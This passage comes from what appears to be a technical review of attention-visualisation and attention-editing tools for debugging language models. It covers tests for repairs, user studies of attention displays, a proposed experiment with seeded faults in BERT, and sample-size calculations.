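Changing the attention weights may also leave the predictions much the same, as with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries. Training on human marks might then produce a sensible attention map in a model that still relies on the wrong information by another route. GRADIA's results show a similar gap between better maps and better answers, even though its maps depend directly on the score for the predicted class.

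*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* also used extra training to reshape a language model's attention, but to reduce the number of links rather than to make the model use links that people had chosen. Only two of the 15 studies in the 2021 review used pretrained language models such as BERT, and the review found no study comparing repair methods across tasks or model types.

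### Testing a repair

A developer should choose the test cases before making the repair and keep all but the original case out of the training data. For the two greens, the tests could look like this:

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | The green jacket and the green tea | The repair didn't work |
| Similar case, same label | "A man with a white dog is eating rice" and "A man is eating white rice" (neutral) | The model learned only the original pair |
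| Similar case, different label | "A woman in a jacket is drinking green tea" and "A woman is drinking green tea" (entailment) | The repair went too far |
| Unrelated cases | The rest of the development set | The repair damaged something else |

The third test is easy to leave out, and Parikh and colleagues' basic model can't pass both it and the first. For the seeded star, the equivalent test would use photographs of men with stars.

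A few similar test cases aren't enough to confirm a repair. A repaired model that gets 30 out of 30 cases right could still fail on nearly 10% of similar ones. The cases should also vary in wording, because the model may get 30 sentences from one article right for the same reason.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage a repair does to unrelated cases. If a repair corrects 200 of 10,000 pairs and breaks another 200, accuracy stays the same. The developer should count the corrected and newly broken pairs separately and read the broken ones, which may have something in common. The developer should then add each repaired case to a permanent test set to check whether the next repair breaks it again.

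Finally, the developer should fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same examples and labels, for the same number of steps, but without any guidance about attention. Both versions need several runs with different random seeds. If they do equally well on the similar cases, the labels were enough to make the repair. If the guided version does better, it is useful to train another version with marks in the wrong places. Some training methods help just by restricting what a model can learn, so if misplaced marks work as well as correct ones, the improvement didn't come from showing the model where to attend.

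## Testing whether the interface helps people find and fix errors

Most of the examples so far come from people who built the tools and knew what to look for. To learn whether an interface helps anyone else, researchers have to test it with other people. They can ask for opinions or ratings of how useful it seems, or they can set a task and score the results. For a debugging tool, the most direct test is to compare how many errors people find and fix with and without the attention display.

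These measures can disagree. A developer may enjoy using an interface, rate it 6 out of 7, and still blame the wrong part of the model.

Studies of attention displays have mostly collected opinions and ratings, but two larger experiments gave people tasks to do with related displays. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested how people read saliency maps of photographs. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared editable explanations with read-only ones.

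| Study | What it measured | Participants | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2018 library | Opinions | 5 doctoral students | Try the tool for 30 minutes | None | Most could refine their queries, but some wanted more guidance |
| Liu and colleagues, NLIZE | Opinions | 4 visualization researchers, then 5 doctoral students | Watch a demonstration; the students also tried the tool for 30 minutes | None | The students found it convenient for testing hypotheses |
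| Munz and colleagues | Perceived usefulness | 11 visualization and language-processing experts | Explore a translated article | None | Attention view rated 5.6 out of 7 |
| *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* | Perceived usefulness and workload | 5 medical experts | Classify 200 articles each | Plain text and three attention displays | Low ratings for highlighted words, lowest with bars |
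| Zhao and colleagues | Judgements in a reading task | 90 students and online recruits | Decide whether saliency maps fit an object | Masks, contours and heatmaps | The drawing method affected which maps people accepted |
| Chen and colleagues | Task performance | 43 people from a university | Predict a model's output | Read-only rules and two kinds of editable rules | Editors predicted better, but their models did worse on the original data |

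None of these studies measured whether people find more errors with an attention display than without one.

### Feedback from people who tried the tools

Five doctoral students who knew language processing tried the 2018 library by Liu and colleagues. Most said they could refine their queries step by step and spot possible problems with the model. Some thought the tool might not give enough guidance to people without a deep understanding of the model. This is a difficulty with an attention editor because the matrix doesn't show which weight to change.

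Liu and colleagues first demonstrated NLIZE to four visualization researchers, who had trouble telling the types of prediction apart and seeing which label was correct. After fixing these problems, Liu and colleagues gave the tool to five doctoral students in language processing. The students could use the graph and matrix views almost immediately. They typically typed in two similar sentences, changed a few words or negated one sentence, and checked the attention and the prediction again. One wanted to examine several similar examples at once, and those who didn't work on natural language inference found the number of views challenging at first.

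The same six researchers wrote both papers, which report the same number of students and the same session length. The papers may therefore describe the same five students, although neither says so. Counting them as ten people could double the apparent evidence.

Sessions like these are useful for exposing design problems, such as a missing legend. They also show that people other than the designers can complete the debugging loop in half an hour, as one student did when he corrected an alignment and found that the prediction stayed wrong. But nobody gave the students a known fault to find, and no comparison group worked with ordinary scripts, so the sessions can't show whether NLIZE made the students better at debugging.

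Munz and colleagues collected ratings from 11 volunteers at their own university, six of them experts in visualization and five in language processing. After a short introduction, the volunteers explored a translation of the German Wikipedia article on autonomous driving for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. The attention view scored 5.6 out of 7 for effectiveness (standard deviation 0.8), compared with 5.6 for the search view and 5.9 for the view for filtering sentences by measures such as confidence. The volunteers apparently liked the attention view about as much as the rest of the tool.

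A view's rating can also depend on the errors in the test document. The volunteers rated the view that lists specialist terms 6.5 for ease of understanding but only 4.4 for effectiveness. Munz and colleagues believe this was because the article contained too few mistranslations that the view could reveal. An attention view might likewise score badly on a document in which the model skipped no words.

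Munz and colleagues report only one comment about the attention view, which was that it showed how sentence structure differs between languages. That is useful, but it isn't a model error. The prototype used an older recurrent model with a single attention map, so the ratings don't cover the later transformer version. Munz and colleagues suggest that a future study include the tool's intended users, such as translators, and compare the tool with manual translation.

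Feedback on transformer viewers is similar. Experts who tried the 144-head scatterplot grid described earlier valued being able to compare all the heads at once. They also wanted to load their own data, label heads more quickly and follow attention through the model to test hypotheses. The designers call the viewer an exploratory tool and say that adapting it for hypothesis testing might make it useful for practical debugging. The experts' comments are therefore more useful for deciding what to build next than for judging how well the viewer helps people find errors.

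### Five medical experts and four displays

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* is closer to a controlled test because it compares the same task with and without attention visualizations. Five medical experts each classified 200 articles by study design, using a browser extension for Epistemonikos, a database of medical evidence. The categories included systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies, and randomized trials. For each article, the experts saw the abstract, the category predicted by the transformer XLNet and the probability of that category.

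The abstract appeared either as plain text or with attention shown in one of three ways: darker backgrounds behind words with more weight, darker type for those words, or longer bars under them. The weights came from the model's last layer, averaged over its heads. After classifying each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability were on a scale from 1 to 5.

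The highlighted words got low ratings. The paper gives these averages (a dash marks an average it doesn't give):

| Type of article | Background colour | Dark or light type | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomized trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomized trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

On average, the experts rated the helpfulness of the predicted probability above 4 for every type of article, whichever display they saw. They found this single measure of the model's certainty much more helpful than dozens of weights.

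Bars scored low even though people generally judge lengths more accurately than shades of colour. An expert reading an abstract probably wants to notice a few important words rather than compare their exact weights, and a bar under every word makes the text harder to read. Someone about to edit a weight has more use for the exact value, so bars might do better in a debugging tool.

The weights may have been right despite the low ratings. If "randomized" appears in the first sentence of an abstract, a doctor will notice it without a coloured background. Averaging the heads may also have blurred a useful pattern in one of them. The study could have added a condition that highlighted words chosen by a different method, such as leave-one-out. If those highlights had scored just as badly, the problem would probably be highlighting in general, not attention.

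The experts also filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. High scores are bad in every column except performance, which measures how well the experts thought they had done.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
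| Dark or light type | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour scored lowest for demand and effort, but the experts thought they had done best with plain text and found it the least frustrating. The researchers suggest that plain text may have benefited from being familiar, since Epistemonikos normally shows plain text.

With five people, these differences are very uncertain. Mental demand was 8.9 points lower with background colour than with plain text, but the standard deviations were 27 and 25. If each expert gave one score per display, each average has a standard error of 11 or 12 points, which is larger than the difference. Comparing each expert's own scores across displays might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report this. The many helpfulness ratings also came from only five people, so one expert who disliked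 bars could have supplied a large number of low ratings.

In a second phase, the experts could choose their favourite display or turn the highlighting off. Their choices would have been a useful check on the ratings, but the paper gives no figures for them.

The paper also doesn't compare the experts' accuracy or speed across the displays. There may have been too few model errors for a comparison to show much. XLNet had an average F1 of 0.97 on 18,854 test articles. If it was also wrong about 3% of the time in the study, each expert saw around six errors, or one or two per display. An expert could have ignored the highlights and still done well by accepting every prediction.

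### How the drawing affects judgements

In a study with many more participants, Zhao and colleagues also found that the way an explanation is drawn affects how people respond to it. Ninety people each looked at 60 photographs, every one with a saliency map. A third saw the maps as heatmaps, a third as contour lines, and a third as masks, which show only the regions above a cutoff. Each map appeared in nine versions with different display settings, and people selected every version that captured the object well.

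People accepted more versions as the fit between map and object improved, and the increase was almost twice as steep for contours and heatmaps as for masks. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps and another accepted three of the nine masks. The saliency values were identical, so the difference came from the drawing, the viewer or both. Across the whole study, people seem to have used the extra shades to discount weaker regions, which a mask can't distinguish from strong ones.

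People also accepted more versions of maps that spread beyond the object (3.59 on average) than of maps that covered only part of it (2.41). This tolerance could be a problem in debugging, because a saliency map that covers a person and the snowboard beside them may look reasonable even if the classifier relies mainly on the snowboard. In text, a reader might likewise approve of an attention display because it highlights the right word, and overlook a wrong word highlighted in the same shade.

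Adjustable thresholds could make this worse. When maps spread too far, people tended to accept higher cutoffs, which shrink the visible region towards the object. A developer who adjusts the threshold until the map looks sensible may hide evidence of a fault.

Zhao and colleagues' participants judged whether a map fitted an object, not whether the classifier was right or why it had failed. Most were probably not machine-learning experts, who might read the maps differently. The study is good evidence that changing how a map is drawn can alter people's judgements, but it doesn't show which way of drawing it helps them find faults.

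### Editing an explanation compared with reading it

Editable attention tools are based on the assumption that people learn more by changing a model than by looking at it. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea, but their participants edited decision rules, not attention weights. In one example, a neural network used five facts about a person, such as their age and education, to predict whether they had a high income. The interface displayed the network as a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the person is over 40.

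Of the 43 participants, 15 could only read the tree. Another 14 could rewrite it, and the system turned their rules into a new network. The other 14 used CoExplain, which also let them ask for better thresholds or a better arrangement of the questions. All participants worked on incomes, house prices and heart disease. For each topic, they first saw guideline rules that came from different data than the network's training data, which gave them a reason to disagree with the network.

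They then predicted the AI's answers in 20 cases per topic, first without seeing the tree and then with it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions each time.

| Topic | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 → 77.1 | 80.6 → 87.5 | 81.4 → 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6 → 61.9 | 82.5 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 → 74.4 | 89.2 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 93.9 |

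Both editing groups predicted the AI much better than the read-only group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, in which people learn material better if they produce it themselves.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the editors were predicting networks built from their own rules, while the readers were predicting a network trained by someone else. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Having people write the rules is a sensible way to make an AI predictable, but a developer usually has to understand a model whose behaviour nobody wrote down. In a fairer test of understanding, everyone would predict the same original network after some of them had experimented with edits.

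The editors were already 14 to 29 percentage points ahead of the readers before anyone saw the tree, which also supports this explanation. Seeing the tree then improved predictions by an average of 8.2 points for readers, 5.9 for people with the basic editor and 9.0 for people with CoExplain. Most of the editors' advantage therefore existed before they saw the tree, although their high starting scores left less room for improvement.

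It is also unclear whether the groups were fully random. Chen and colleagues say they assigned participants at random, but they also say the later analysis includes prediction results from their earlier design study with 14 people. Those 14 may be the group with the basic editor.

On the kind of data the network was originally trained on, edited networks were less accurate, averaging 69.9% with CoExplain and 59.8% with the basic editor, compared with 78.9% for the read-only networks. On data that matched the guideline rules, edited networks averaged higher accuracy, at 75.7% with CoExplain and 71.4% with the basic editor, compared with 49.5% for read-only, although the overall effect of the interface was not statistically significant there. Whether the edits counted as repairs therefore depended on which data the network was supposed to handle.

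CoExplain's suggestions also saved effort. Its users spent an average of 3.36 minutes editing, compared with 7.18 minutes for users of the basic editor, and made 9 changes instead of 14. Some valued help with numbers they didn't know, such as a normal maximum heart rate. An attention tool might similarly suggest which weights to test first, the kind of guidance some users of the 2018 library wanted.

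The results may not carry over to attention weights, because rules are much easier to interpret. "Age over 40" has a plain meaning and applies to every case, while a weight of 0.4 in one head applies to one pair of tokens in one input. The decision trees also matched the networks' predictions about 97% of the time. An attention map has no such figure, so a user who understands the map may still not be able to predict the model's output.

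### A study with seeded errors

Researchers could test error-finding directly by putting known faults into a model and asking people to diagnose them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list several ways to create faults in text models, such as training on wrong labels or on very few examples. They also suggest adding misleading clues, called decoys, to the training text. The choice of participants needs care too. Of the 15 studies of human debugging that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, four used simulated feedback instead of real people, and the only one that collected feedback on attention didn't report who gave it.

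Suppose the researchers use the base version of BERT to classify sentence pairs and prepare eight copies of the model:

| Copies | Seeded error | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A changed query matrix makes one or more heads attend to the wrong words | Attention |
| 1 | The vector for "heap" is swapped with the vector for an unrelated word | Word vectors |
| 1 | A decoy word appears in many training examples with the same label | Training text |
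| 1 | Many training examples have the wrong label | Training labels |
| 1 | None, but the human labels on the test pairs are doubtful | No fault in the model |

Researchers should first check that each fault causes the errors that participants will see. BERT may work normally with one damaged head because other heads carry the same information. If undoing the damage doesn't correct the errors, they don't have a reliable right answer to score participants' answers against.

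The faults should also be neither obvious nor impossible to find. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a debugging method that worked better on a serious fault, gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on a subtler mismatch between types of product review. Researchers could adjust the difficulty in a pilot study until about half of the people without an attention view succeed. People who didn't design the interface should choose the faults, because designers may choose the ones their tool shows best.

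Half of the participants would use the full tool. The other half would use the same tool without the attention view or sliders, but could still change words, rerun the model and compare predictions. If the second group had only a command line, the study might just show that a convenient interface is faster than typing commands. Both groups need the same amount of training and a short qualifying test, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, so that confusion about the task doesn't affect the results.

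Participants would have 20 minutes per model to name the fault, support their diagnosis with an example and choose a repair from a list. Someone who doesn't know which interface they used would score four results:

- Finding: whether the participant named the right part of the model.
- False alarms: how often the participant blamed attention when the fault was elsewhere or there was no fault.
- Time: how long a correct diagnosis took.
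- Repair: how many unseen cases the chosen repair corrected and how many it broke.

False alarms matter especially because an attention view may lead people to blame attention more often. Suppose people with the view identify 80% of the attention faults but also blame attention in 50% of the models with other faults. People without it identify 60% and have a false-alarm rate of 20%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the rate of correct identification gives 30 points with the view and 40 without it, so the view has made people worse at telling attention faults from other faults. If the researchers counted only the attention faults found, the view would look better.

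Average times can mislead too. For example, five of ten people without the view might find a fault in 4 minutes each while the rest fail. Of ten people with the view, five might also take 4 minutes and three more might take 15. The average time for successful people would then be 4 minutes without the view and about 8 with it, even though more people found the fault with the view. Researchers should compare how many people in each group have found the fault after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes.

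Collecting usefulness ratings before participants learn their scores would also be worthwhile. If people who rate the attention view highly find no more faults than people who give it low ratings, ratings from earlier studies are a poor substitute for measuring performance. If ratings closely match performance, later studies could rely on them with more confidence.

### How many people the study needs

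Five people are too few to show that the interface helps most users succeed, even if all five do. If the true success rate were 48%, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cutoff for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. A perfect result is therefore still compatible with a success rate below half.

For two groups, the required size depends on the success rates the researchers want to tell apart. Let p₁ be the rate without the attention view, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ their average. If each person diagnoses one fault, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

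$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 70%, the top of the fraction is (1.36 + 0.57)², or about 3.72, and the bottom is 0.04, so the study needs 93 people per group, or 186 in total.

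| Success without the view | Success with the view | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 95% | 15 |

Groups of 15, the size of the largest group in Chen and colleagues' experiment, would be large enough to detect a difference only if the attention view helped almost everyone succeed. Their experiment could detect smaller differences because each person made many predictions.

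Researchers can do the same here by having each person diagnose all eight models. Eight diagnoses from one person provide less information than eight from different people, because someone who is good at debugging will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the number of diagnoses must be multiplied by 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. Each group would then need about 223 diagnoses, which 28 people could provide in up to 2 hours and 40 minutes each, not counting training. The calculation also applies only to those eight faults, so another team should repeat the study with different ones.

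The study could include a third group that sees the attention weights but cannot edit them. Comparing this group with the other two would show whether any benefit comes from seeing the weights or from changing them. Making three comparisons instead of one increases the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among them corrects for this, but raises the required sample to 125 people per group, or 375 in total, to detect an increase in correct diagnoses from 50% to 70% if each person diagnoses one fault.
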